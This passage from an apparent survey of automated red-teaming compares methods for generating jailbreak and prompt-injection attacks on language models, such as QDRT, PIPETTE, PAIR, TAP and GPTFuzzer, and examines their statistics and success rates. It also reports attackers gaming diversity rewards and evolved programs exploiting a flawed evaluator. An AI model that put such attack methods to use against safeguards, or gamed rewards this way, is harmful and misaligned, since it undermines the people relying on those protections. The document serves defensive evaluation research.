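| Reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0% |
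| With novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 1% |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 15% |
| Several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 | 3% |
| Several attempts, style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 | 3% |

The full method raised the distance in style from 0.05 to 0.48 and lowered the success rate by 17 points. An untrained attacker given only the plain example reached a distance of 0.67 but succeeded just 1% of the time.

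The last column shows that the attackers mostly wrote whatever triggered the moderation model, regardless of their goals. Half of the success reward came from that model's score, and that half was easier to earn. A developer who used this attacker to test hundreds of different harms would have tested far fewer.

In a second task, the attacker hid instructions in web pages or other material that the target read. Meeting the goal was the only measure of success there, so the attacker couldn't ignore the goal. The full method succeeded 35% of the time with a style distance of 0.62, compared with 32% and 0.56 for one attempt per goal. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so this task provides little evidence that several attempts help.

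*CoFiBreak* (2026) likewise argues that embedding distance confuses a difference in intent with a difference in attack. It sorts strategies into broad and then finer categories, and rewards an attacker for using different ones across multi-turn conversations. The attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful fine-grained strategies as the strongest baseline. But the list of strategies is fixed during training, so new ones can't be added.

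### Training on an archive

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT) also starts from a fixed list. It uses the 154-cell grid described earlier, and tells the attacker which cell to aim for. The reward for a prompt *x* aimed at category *c* and style *s* is

*r*(*c*, *s*, *x*) = E[*p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) × *p*(*s* | *x*) × *r*(*x*, *y*)],

the average over responses *y* of three numbers. These are the probability that the response falls into the right category, the probability that the prompt has the right style, and the "unsafe" score. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the reward is 0.50. If the attacker falls back on its favourite style and the second number drops to 0.05, the reward is only 0.03, however unsafe the response.

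QDRT builds on Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet, which spends about half its training steps on stored prompts. QDRT organises this store as a MAP-Elites archive in which each cell holds several prompts. A full cell accepts a new prompt only if it scores higher than the worst one there. When training targets a cell, the examples come from that cell, so a style that works less often stays in the training data.

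QDRT also divides the styles among four attackers, giving each a few. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles by cycling through the attackers and giving each one the remaining style it produces most often. One attacker can then specialise in role play without another losing its ability to use slang.

The table gives the QD-score and coverage on three targets. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method that ignores variety.

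| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 64.2, 58% | 63.9, 58% | 81.2, 68% |
| GFlowNets | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| Fine-tuning by cell, no reinforcement learning | 64.0, 75% | 66.3, 83% | 101.1, 82% |
| QDRT | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

The paper reports improvements of 25.97% in QD-score and 27.63% in coverage over earlier methods, and mentions both REINFORCE and GFlowNets. However, these figures are the average relative gains over GFlowNets alone. The average gains over REINFORCE are larger, at about 55% in QD-score and 60% in coverage.

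QDRT's higher coverage did not consistently come with lower effectiveness. Its average score per filled cell was about the same as GFlowNets' on Llama, lower on Gemma (0.62 vs. 0.67) and higher on Qwen (0.86 vs. 0.82). But these averages use only the best prompt in each cell, so they don't show how often a typical prompt succeeds.

The third row shows an attacker that the team fine-tuned on example prompts labelled with their cells, before any reinforcement learning. It already covered as much of the grid as the GFlowNets or slightly more, so naming the desired cell accounts for part of QDRT's advantage in coverage. The GFlowNets weren't told which cell to target, and their reward didn't depend on the grid.

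In tests on smaller targets, the archive and the cell-based reward each improved the results, and reassigning the styles worked better than assigning them at random. The number of attackers mattered less. On Gemma-2-9B, two attackers scored 91.3, four scored 93.9 and eight scored 99.6, while coverage stayed between 96% and 98%.

### Rewording the same few strategies

Most of these rewards measure variety through words, embeddings or a list of styles. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PIPETTE* that an attacker can satisfy rewards based on wording or embeddings by rephrasing a few strategies. They study attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. One strategy is to claim that the user's task is already finished, which an attacker can word in thousands of ways.

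There is good evidence that a trained attacker can vary its wording without varying its strategy. RL-Hammer, an attacker from 2025, was trained with diversity rewards based on BLEU and embedding distance. Its developers reported that it earned them by changing capital letters and wording or by adding irrelevant text at the start. *Learning to Attack and Defend* tried two methods of keeping the attacker's word choices random. One increased an entropy bonus when attacks were failing and reduced it when they succeeded. Both methods made the wording more random, but with the other method, or with neither, the attacker almost always presented its request as part of a thriller or crime novel. The paper concluded that the reward has to measure strategy or meaning.

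He and colleagues also claim that attacks from collapsed attackers are poor training data for making a target more resistant. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith, which uses an entropy bonus, on 560 training tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train the target to resist the attacks each had found. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. But after training on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks still succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

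The test had only 40 tasks, so that is a difference of eight. In the other three comparisons, PISmith's data gave worse protection twice, by only one or two tasks, and slightly better protection once. The results show that a higher success rate in training doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they are too weak to show that it makes the defence worse.

PIPETTE tries to reward new strategies directly:

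1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task such as names and account numbers.
2. An algorithm condenses the embeddings of these descriptions into a dictionary of 32 basic strategies. It represents each description as a combination of a few entries, since one attack can use several strategies at once.
3. For each new attack, a second language model sees the five most relevant entries and rates how completely they explain it. The result is an *explainability score*, ES, between 0 and 1.
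4. The attacker earns a coverage reward of success × (1 − ES), in addition to the ordinary reward for success.

A successful attack with an ES of 0.25 earns an extra 0.75 in reward, while a reworded version of a known strategy earns almost nothing. A failed attack earns nothing, no matter how unusual it is. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old descriptions, so the attacker can't collect the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy.

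To test whether the older attackers had stopped finding new strategies, He and colleagues built a dictionary at each of nine points in training from everything each attacker had found so far. They measured how well each dictionary explained ChatInject, a set of attacks that none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE's score later reached about 0.60. On Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer levelled off at 0.35 and PIPETTE reached 0.77.

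The plateau fits the claim, but the score is a doubtful measure of it. PISmith's score drifted down during training even though its collection of attacks only grew and so can't have lost strategies. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the collection. If so, a flat curve could mean that the attacker had stopped finding new strategies, or that it was still finding them but thousands of repeats kept the score from rising. PIPETTE's attacker also trained on the same kind of score that the test uses, and nobody has checked the grading model against human judgment. In addition, ChatInject is only one family of attacks.

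The defence results are better evidence because they don't use the score. The table shows how often the strongest of the three unfamiliar attacks succeeded after the target had trained on each attacker's data, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating safe behaviour.

| Target and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
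| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's attacks gave the best protection in all four rows, beating the better of the two other methods by three to six tasks. The coverage reward did not visibly reduce attack success, since PIPETTE succeeded on more training tasks than the other methods on both models (71% on Qwen3-4B and 41% on Llama 3.1 8B).

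The coverage reward may not be the only reason PIPETTE's attacks produce a stronger defence. PIPETTE collected 8,299 successful attacks on Qwen3-4B, compared with 7,132 for PISmith and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. It also trained on 12 tasks per step, while the other two trained on four, so its attacks may have prepared the target for a wider range of situations even if they used the same strategies. He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and sampling, and say they haven't established that low strategy coverage is the only cause of weak defences. Running PIPETTE's attacker with the same sampling but without the coverage reward would help to separate these explanations, but the paper's ablations remove parts of the defence instead.

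## Does guided search find more than random sampling?

Guided search usually finds more failures than random sampling in the same time, but those failures tend to be less varied. All the methods described so far use selection, an archive or training to decide what to try next. Without a random baseline, a tester can't tell what this guidance adds.

### Why testers want a random baseline

A search can do well simply because the problem is easy. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) gives the example of an award-winning 2009 paper on automatic bug fixing. Its genetic algorithm evolved 40 candidate patches for ten generations, or 400 evaluations. For half of the programs, it needed no more than 41 evaluations on average, so it typically found a patch in the random first population. The paper had no random baseline, and Arcuri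 and Briand think random search would probably have done about as well.

For adversarial prompts, the natural baseline is *best-of-N sampling*. An attacker model writes *N* prompts for the same goal without seeing any results, and the target responds to each one. The tester keeps the most successful prompt, or counts the goal as met if any prompt succeeds. For a fair comparison, *N* should equal the guided method's query limit, and both methods should use the same attacker model and instructions. The comparison between EvoTox and random search, described earlier, did not meet this standard.

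Best-of-N sampling can be hard to beat. If each prompt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 prompts will meet the goal 87% of the time, so a guided search that only matches that rate with 100 queries has gained nothing from its guidance. Testers have to run this baseline rather than calculate it from the average success rate, because success rates can differ between goals. If prompts succeed 4% of the time on half of the goals and never on the other half, the average is still 2%, but best-of-100 meets only 49% of the goals.

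Plain sampling can also find many failures if testers can run many queries. The untrained attacker in Perez and colleagues' study drew about 18,500 offensive replies this way.

### Repeated runs and effect sizes

A single run of a randomized method is weak evidence of how well the method works. In an example from Arcuri and Briand, random testing finds its first failure after 24 tests in one run, 2 in the next and 274 in a third. The mean is 100 tests, but none of the three runs is close to it.

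A review of 16 software engineering papers from 2009 that used randomized algorithms found that half relied on a single run and only six had at least 30. Five used statistical tests, and none reported a standardized effect size. The review recommends running each method at least 1,000 times on each problem, or explaining why this isn't possible.

They also recommend the *Mann-Whitney U test*, which ranks the results of two methods together and checks whether one method's results tend to rank higher. The test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

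The more familiar *t-test* compares means, and it can disagree with the U test. If each random prompt has a 1% chance of success, the first success takes 100 queries on average, but half of all runs need 69 or fewer because a few very long runs raise the mean. Suppose a guided method needs 85 queries on average, with results spread symmetrically around that mean. With enough runs, the t-test would favour the guided method because its mean is lower, while the U test could favour random sampling because it is faster in most pairs of runs.

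With enough runs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Arcuri and Briand therefore ask for an effect size as well, and recommend the Vargha-Delaney measure Â₁₂. It estimates the probability that a run of the first method gives a higher result than a run of the second, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to give higher results.

Suppose guided search finds 5, 8 and 9 failures in three runs, and random sampling finds 4, 6 and 7. Guided search wins seven of the nine possible pairings, so Â₁₂ is 7/9, or 0.78. The usual formula gives the same answer from ranks:

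Â₁₂ = (*R*₁/*m* − (*m* + 1)/2) / *n*,

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of runs and *R*₁ is the sum of the first method's ranks. The guided runs rank second, fifth and sixth from the bottom, so *R*₁ is 13 and Â₁₂ is (13/3 − 2)/3.

Three runs per method are too few to make this result convincing, since the exact p-value is 0.40. Even if all three guided runs had beaten all three random runs, the p-value would only fall to 0.10. With six runs per method, the same outcome would give a p-value of about 0.002. The effect size Â₁₂ is 1 whenever every guided run beats every random run, whether guided search finds twice as many failures or only a few more, so testers should also report the average number of failures each method finds.

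If a tester has to pick between two methods that need the same resources, Arcuri and Briand recommend the one that performed better rather than a random choice, even if the evidence for it is weak and the p-value is above 0.05.

### Guided search on 18 configurations

In a September 2026 study, Sorokin and colleagues compared guided and random search on 18 configurations. Six were language models tested for unsafe answers. The other 12 came from running four assistants on three models each. Two of the assistants were for navigation and two were for car control, and each pair had one open-source assistant and one from BMW.

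The study compared these methods:

- *Random sampling* picks features such as topic, tone and spelling errors at random, and a generator model turns them into a prompt.
- *Combinatorial testing* plans its prompts to cover combinations of four features at a time.
- *Plain guided search* uses a genetic algorithm that looks only for failures.
- *Diversified search* also rewards distance from earlier failures, and regularly replaces the weakest candidates with new ones. A *uniform* version draws the replacements at random, while a *greedy* version draws several for each place and keeps the one furthest from the archive.
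- *ASTRAL*, an earlier tool, works through a table of safety categories and styles. It took part only in the safety tests.

Random sampling is a strong baseline here because it uses the same features and generator model as the guided searches. It resembles best-of-N sampling, except that the instructions vary from prompt to prompt.

Each method ran six times on each configuration, for two hours per run. The whole study took 48 days of running time. With 1,000 runs instead of six, it would have taken about 22 years.

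The next table shows the safety results. It gives each method's average number of failures per run and its coverage, which is the share of failure clusters found in a sample of its failures. The samples were the same size for every method.

| Method | Failures, GPT-4o | Coverage, GPT-4o | Failures, six targets | Coverage, six targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guided search | 216 | 58% | 207 | 50% |
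| Diversified, uniform | 96 | 74% | 115 | 60% |
| Diversified, greedy | 114 | 69% | 120 | 58% |
| Combinatorial testing | 79 | 73% | 83 | 61% |
| ASTRAL | 73 | 50% | 82 | 48% |
| Random sampling | 77 | 76% | 77 | 65% |

Plain guided search found the most failures on all six targets, between 1.9 and 7.5 times as many as random sampling. The methods had equal time but may have run different numbers of tests, though this probably doesn't explain the lead. In the first STELLAR study (January 2026), Sorokin and colleagues also measured failures per test, and on the safety targets guided search's failure rate was on average 2.2 times that of the best baseline.

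Even so, random sampling found at least 20 apparent failures per run on every safety target, so a tester who wanted only one example would not have needed guided search.

The advantage was smaller on some assistants. On the open-source navigation assistant, plain guided search found an average of 136 failures and random sampling found 50. On BMW's navigation assistant, the averages were 196 and 125. Guided search had little or no advantage on BMW's car-control assistant. With GPT-5, the two diversified versions found 31 and 29 failures there, compared with 32 for random sampling and 36 for combinatorial testing. The study doesn't explain this result.

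*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) also compared guided search with a random baseline. The task was to choose sets of text changes, such as typing errors and synonyms, that alter a model's answers at low cost. One of the four search algorithms achieved the highest fitness in every experiment, but the fitness score doesn't measure how varied the failures were.

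### A significant difference that went unreported

Sorokin and colleagues report no statistically relevant difference in failures between plain and diversified search in the safety tests, but their figures for GPT-4o contradict this. Plain search found 216 ± 17 failures, compared with 96 ± 9 for the uniform version of diversified search and 114 ± 14 for the greedy version.

If the ± figures are standard deviations, none of a method's six runs can be more than √5 (about 2.24) standard deviations from its average. The worst run of plain search therefore found at least 178 failures, and the best run of either diversified version found at most 147. Plain search found more failures in all 36 pairings with each version, so Â₁₂ is 1 and the exact p-value is about 0.002.

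The same calculation separates plain search from the uniform version on DeepSeek-V2-16B. On the other four targets the runs may overlap, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the differences are significant. But diversified search had the lower average on all six targets, and across them it found 42% to 44% fewer failures than plain search. In their conclusion, Sorokin and colleagues call the two failure rates comparable, which understates how much diversification reduced the number of failures found in the safety tests.

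### What counted as a failure

All these counts depend on GPT-4o mini, which acted as the judge. It had an *F1 score* of 0.79 on 1,000 labelled questions and answers from an existing safety dataset. F1 combines *precision*, the share of reported failures that are real, with *recall*, the share of real failures that the judge reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If precision and recall were both 0.79, about one in five reported failures would be a false alarm, and the judge would miss about one in five real ones.

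These errors may have inflated guided search's count more than random sampling's, because GPT-4o mini also provided the graded score that guided the search. But false alarms would have to be very common to cancel guided search's lead on GPT-4o. If 79% of random sampling's 77 failures were real, it found 61 real failures. Plain guided search would fall to 61 only if 72% of its 216 failures were false alarms.

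The definition of a failure is a more serious problem. Under the judge's instructions, a refusal on ethical or legal grounds counts as safe and any other response counts as unsafe. But one example prompt asks about the psychological effects of adult content, a question that a model can answer without causing harm. Some of the reported failures may therefore be harmless answers, and guided search may partly have learned to find questions that the target will answer.

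### More failures, but fewer kinds

Random sampling reached more failure clusters than plain guided search on all six safety targets, and more than both diversified versions on four. The results on the assistants were more mixed:

| System | Plain guided | Diversified, uniform | Diversified, greedy | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50% | 60% | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 75% | 84% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
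| Navigation, BMW | 94% | 98% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 47% | 47% | 50% | 28% | 54% |
| Car control, BMW | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | 73% | 78% |

The greedy version matched random sampling's average coverage and found more failures on four of the five systems and nearly as many on the fifth. This is the study's best argument for guided search for a tester who wants both many failures and varied ones. The argument is weakest for the safety tests, where the greedy version found about 55% more failures than random sampling but its coverage was seven points lower.

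Deliberately varying the inputs doesn't guarantee varied failures. On the open-source car-control assistant, combinatorial testing found more than twice as many failures as random sampling but reached only about half as many clusters.

Equal-sized samples can miss rare clusters that a method reached. On GPT-4o, the samples contained at most about 73 failures on average, because ASTRAL found only that many. If two of plain search's 216 failures belonged to a rare cluster, a sample of 73 would miss both about 44% of the time.

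The January study helps to answer this objection because Sorokin and colleagues apparently counted all the failures, as they describe no equal-sized samples there. Random sampling still reached more clusters on four of the six safety targets, by five to ten percentage points. The methods tied on GPT-4o, and guided search led by 98% to 96% on GPT-5-Chat. The extra failures from guided search therefore mostly fell into clusters that it had already reached.

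In the September results, random sampling had its largest coverage lead over plain guided search on GPT-OSS-120B, at 54% to 25%. This was also the target on which it found the fewest failures, about 21 per run. These results don't support Sorokin and colleagues' argument that random sampling only competes on weaker targets, where failures are easy to find.

Random sampling also draws every safety category equally often. This may raise its coverage without revealing more kinds of failure, because the clusters partly reflect the variety of the prompts.

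The team asked a BMW specialist to examine the clusters for one configuration, the company's car-control assistant with GPT-5. The specialist merged related clusters into six types of failure, such as ignoring part of a request or refusing a harmless one. The assistant refused, for example, to "kill the fan", probably because it took the slang for something malicious. Sorokin and colleagues don't report how many of the six types each method found, which would be a better comparison than coverage of the original clusters.

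### Simple sampling against evolved programs

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested similar baselines for *code evolution*, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a search algorithm selects which ones to show it next. They compared established systems with two simple methods. *Independent sampling* asks the model for many programs and keeps the best, so it is best-of-N sampling for code. *Sequential sampling* also shows the model some earlier programs that ran without errors, but picks them at random instead of favouring the best.

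With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming tasks. In ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat the specialised system AIDE on six, and independent sampling on two. Using earlier attempts can therefore help even without selection by fitness.

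The mathematical comparison is weaker than it looks because Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Ranking the methods would take far more runs by Arcuri and Briand's standards.

The set-up sometimes mattered more than the search method. On one mathematical problem, where lower is better, all the methods improved the best earlier result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem, all of them reached 0.3482. In another test, ShinkaEvolve found the best known solution in all three runs when its instructions contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

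Selection also went wrong when the scores were noisy. Gideoni and colleagues had several methods design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small language model. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the questions used for selection and a new set. The new questions were probably harder, but the accuracy of a simple majority vote fell by only about five points. When they tested the selected procedures again on the original questions, accuracy was lower than first reported, so luck had helped those procedures get selected. They suggest giving every candidate a quick test and then retesting the best ones more thoroughly.

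### When the number of runs changes the winner

Even with several runs, the ranking of two methods can depend on how the tester combines the results. Suppose one method always scores 60, while another scores 50 nine times out of ten and 90 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 60 against 54. But if the tester runs each method ten times and keeps the best result, the second has the higher expected best score, about 76 against 60.

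Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found such reversals in practice. They ran three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations each. On a task that involved planning cheap data transfers, AdaEvolve had the highest expected score from a single run, at 1.50 (in thousandths), followed by OpenEvolve at 1.33 and EvoX at 1.19. With the best of 40 runs, EvoX came first at 1.82, followed by AdaEvolve at 1.59 and OpenEvolve at 1.52.

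The score for 40 runs is the score of the best run, so one lucky run can decide the ranking, and another 40 runs might produce a different winner. The study is therefore better evidence that rankings are unstable than that EvoX is the best choice for a large budget.

It also found that longer runs were not always the best use of the budget. On a scheduling task, AdaEvolve did best with 40 iterations per run, so the remaining 160 iterations would have been better used on new runs. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

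More runs also exposed a flaw in one evaluator. AdaEvolve's best scheduling program scored about four times as high as any earlier result, but it scheduled only one of the 100 transactions, and the evaluator didn't check whether the schedule was complete. Only two of the 40 runs produced a program that exploited this flaw, so a study with a single run would have had a 95% chance of missing it.

### What carries over to adversarial prompts

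The finding that simple sampling can match a guided search applies only partly to red teaming. A strong language model can often write a good program without feedback, which makes independent sampling effective. An attacker model may refuse to write adversarial prompts or write poor ones, and if its success rate is close to zero, even a large *N* may not help. Code evolution also looks for one excellent program, while red teamers usually want many different failures. The safety tests by Sorokin and colleagues are more direct evidence, and in them guided search found clearly more failures.

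Noise and set-up are a greater concern in searches for adversarial prompts. These searches tend to select prompts that succeeded partly by luck, so the success rates reported for the best prompts should come from fresh responses. Many attack methods also include detailed human-written instructions, and if the baseline lacks them, the comparison measures the effect of the instructions as well as that of the search.

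The number of runs also matters, because the usual metric, attack success rate per goal, counts the best of several attempts. An attacker with a budget of 90 queries can write 90 independent prompts, refine one prompt 90 times, or hold 30 conversations of three attempts each, as PAIR does. Oved and colleagues compared such ways to divide a budget without new queries, by recalculating results from the logs of their longest runs. Red teamers could do the same with logged attacks, and count the different failures as well as recording the best score.

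## Which family of methods does best?

No published study appears to have tested genetic algorithms, quality-diversity search and attacker models with the same targets, goals, judge and budget, so nobody can say which is best overall. Several studies compare two of the three, but they often compare success rates that measure different things.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the measurements must be valid. They illustrate the first with a medical trial. If one group's survival is measured after two years and the other's after three, the difference is weak evidence of which treatment is better. To meet these conditions, two attack methods must pursue the same goals, be scored by the same judge and have their attempts counted in the same way.

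How a study counts successes can affect an attack's score more than the method does. An attack that succeeds on 2% of tries scores 2% if each goal gets one try, but 87% if each goal gets 100 independent tries and any success counts. If a table gave that attack 100 tries per goal and a second attack only one, the first would rank far higher even if the second succeeded on 40% of tries, 20 times as often.

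Repeated tries can also hide how little an elaborate method adds. One published study gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 tries per goal but sent the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and at least one response was judged a success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeating the unmodified request is a strong baseline.

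The high temperature helps because it spreads the chances of success across more requests. In a related experiment with 49 responses per request, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at most temperature settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with the temperature. Some requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

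The choice of goals matters because some requests succeed without an attack. In the study of 17 methods, between 31% and 52% of the plain requests succeeded on the first try, depending on the target. A method tested on that list has a large advantage over one tested on harder goals.

Even when the same judge scores every method, its errors can make one method look more effective than it is, just as they can make one of two equally vulnerable targets look safer. For example, attacks that add gibberish to a prompt may draw confused replies, which some judges mistake for harmful ones. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately for each attack method.

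### Rainbow Teaming against PAIR

Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming, their quality-diversity search, with PAIR, an instructed attacker model. They tested both methods on the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, using Llama 2 70B to write the prompts. They then sampled four new responses to each final prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any response was harmful.

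| Measure | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Final prompts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Successful prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 66 | 14 |
| Behaviours reached, judged by Llama Guard | 41 | 11 |
| Successful prompts, JailbreakBench's judge | 8 | 1 |
| Behaviours reached, JailbreakBench's judge | 7 | 1 |
| Self-BLEU (higher is more repetitive) | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR on every measure, with half as many final prompts. But JailbreakBench's judge was much stricter, and the difference under that judge could more easily be due to chance. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on seven behaviours and PAIR on one. An exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.03 if PAIR's one success was among those seven, and 0.07 if it wasn't. The choice of attacker model may also have lowered PAIR's score, since an earlier version that used Mixtral succeeded on four behaviours under the same judge.

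The prompt counts don't show how many queries each method used. Each of Rainbow Teaming's final prompts may have replaced many earlier candidates, and PAIR may revise a prompt several times before it stops. The difference in self-BLEU is also hard to interpret. Larger sets tend to score as more repetitive, so if the scores cover all the final prompts, PAIR was at a disadvantage. Rainbow Teaming also worked through a list of ten attack styles, which accounts for some of its variety.

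The result is good evidence that Rainbow Teaming reached more behaviours than this version of PAIR, at least as measured by Llama Guard. It is much weaker evidence about how the two families compare in general.

### All three families in one table

Dang and colleagues compared RainbowPlus, their own quality-diversity method, with nine other methods on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Each request counted as at most one success, no matter how many prompts worked for it. RainbowPlus ran for 400 iterations with ten candidates in each, or about ten per request.

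The table includes a genetic algorithm, AutoDAN, and three attacker-model methods: PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo. Unlike AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo uses an attacker model, which builds up a library of strategies and reuses them. The ten open models, including Llama 2, are older, and most have 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Average, ten open models | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
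| RainbowPlus | 93.8% | 79.0% | 29.0% | 6.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 87.9% | 36.3% | 26.8% | 20.5% |
| AutoDAN | 58.8% | 0.5% | – | – |
| TAP | 54.2% | 9.3% | – | – |
| PAIR | 47.9% | 9.3% | – | – |
| Plain request | 34.0% | 0.8% | 12.3% | 3.3% |

Dang and colleagues report an average of 81.1% for RainbowPlus, 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 47.9% for PAIR. The first two averages cover all 12 target models, but PAIR's excludes the two commercial models, which were the hardest for both RainbowPlus and AutoDAN-Turbo. On the ten open models alone, RainbowPlus leads PAIR by 46 percentage points, compared with 33 in the reported averages.

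Its lead over AutoDAN-Turbo comes almost entirely from Llama 2. Without that model, the two averages differ by only 0.3 points.

A bigger problem is that Dang and colleagues copied the other methods' scores on the open models from earlier papers. Those scores depend on the judges, settings and numbers of attempts in the original experiments, so differences in any of these could explain part of a gap. On the two commercial models, the researchers ran AutoDAN-Turbo themselves. RainbowPlus scored about two points higher than AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4o mini and more than 14 points lower on GPT-4.1 nano.

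Scores also go out of date. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that an attack's published success rate may not hold in its own tests, because the original targets may have been easier to attack than newer models. The benchmark also excludes any model used to create or tune its attacks, since an attack tuned on one model may not work as well on others.

### Equal numbers of target calls

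In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four existing methods themselves (PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM) and gave each the same number of calls to the target. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside one of several prepared scenarios. Every method used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write its prompts, and GPT-4o judged the results.

The table shows the average success rate on HarmBench for five targets, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column gives the total number of calls to models other than the target, averaged over the HarmBench and AdvBench benchmarks.

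| Method | Up to 10 target calls | Up to 30 target calls | Other calls per goal (30-call limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 46% | 63% | 178 |
| TAP | 40% | 51% | 116 |
| PAIR | 33% | 43% | 39 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 18% | 40% | 68 |

The ranking depends on the benchmark. On AdvBench, with 30 calls, TAP scored 75%, ReNeLLM 58%, AutoDAN-Turbo 53% and PAIR 47%. Wen and colleagues' own method, which adds new techniques to a library when existing ones fail, scored 74% on AdvBench and 68% on HarmBench.

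AutoDAN-Turbo was far ahead of PAIR in Dang and colleagues' table but behind it here on HarmBench. The targets here are newer, the attacker model is small, and AutoDAN-Turbo had only a short warm-up to build its library. PAIR may also have underperformed, because it refined one prompt up to 30 times in a single conversation, whereas its designers use many short conversations.

Two methods can make the same number of calls to the target and still differ in total cost. TAP made about 102 calls to write and filter its prompts and 14 to judge the responses, compared with 19 and 20 for PAIR. If the tester pays for every call, TAP's higher success rate may not be worth the extra cost. The calls to other models matter much less if the target's provider limits the number of requests.

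*Fair ASR* (2026) re-evaluates attacks under shared limits on calls to the target model, and argues against converting all resource use into a single measure of computation. Such a measure hides which resource is scarce, and outsiders generally can't tell how much computation a commercial model uses to answer a prompt.

Wen and colleagues' comparison includes no genetic algorithm or quality-diversity search, so it can't rank the three families.

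### Two comparisons across families

The most useful figures for genetic algorithms come from *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review that also tested 13 attacks on ten models. GPTFuzzer, the fuzzing method described earlier, succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 50% for PAIR and 40% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

GPTFuzzer's results varied much more between targets. It succeeded on 93% of goals with GPT-3.5 but only 1% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where PAIR reached 14%. Each method did better on five of the ten models, and PAIR did better on the two that were hardest to attack overall. GPTFuzzer's prompts also transferred poorly, with an average success rate of 8% on models they weren't written for, compared with 28% for PAIR. One possible reason is that developers have trained newer models to refuse the well-known prompts that GPTFuzzer starts from.

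GPTFuzzer used fewer tokens than PAIR, though, averaging about 16,000 per goal on Llama 3 8B compared with PAIR's 74,000. Both took about two minutes. If these averages include failed attempts, GPTFuzzer used roughly 69,000 tokens for each goal it achieved and PAIR used 200,000. Across all 13 attacks, the average ranged from under 900 tokens to 444,000, so the attacks' success rates weren't measured at equal token budgets.

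Xu and colleagues also measured stability by generating ten prompts for each of 12 questions and calculating how much the results varied. GPTFuzzer scored 0.24 and PAIR 0.31, where a lower score means more stable results. But the score is zero whether all ten prompts succeed or all ten fail, so a low score doesn't show that an attack works.

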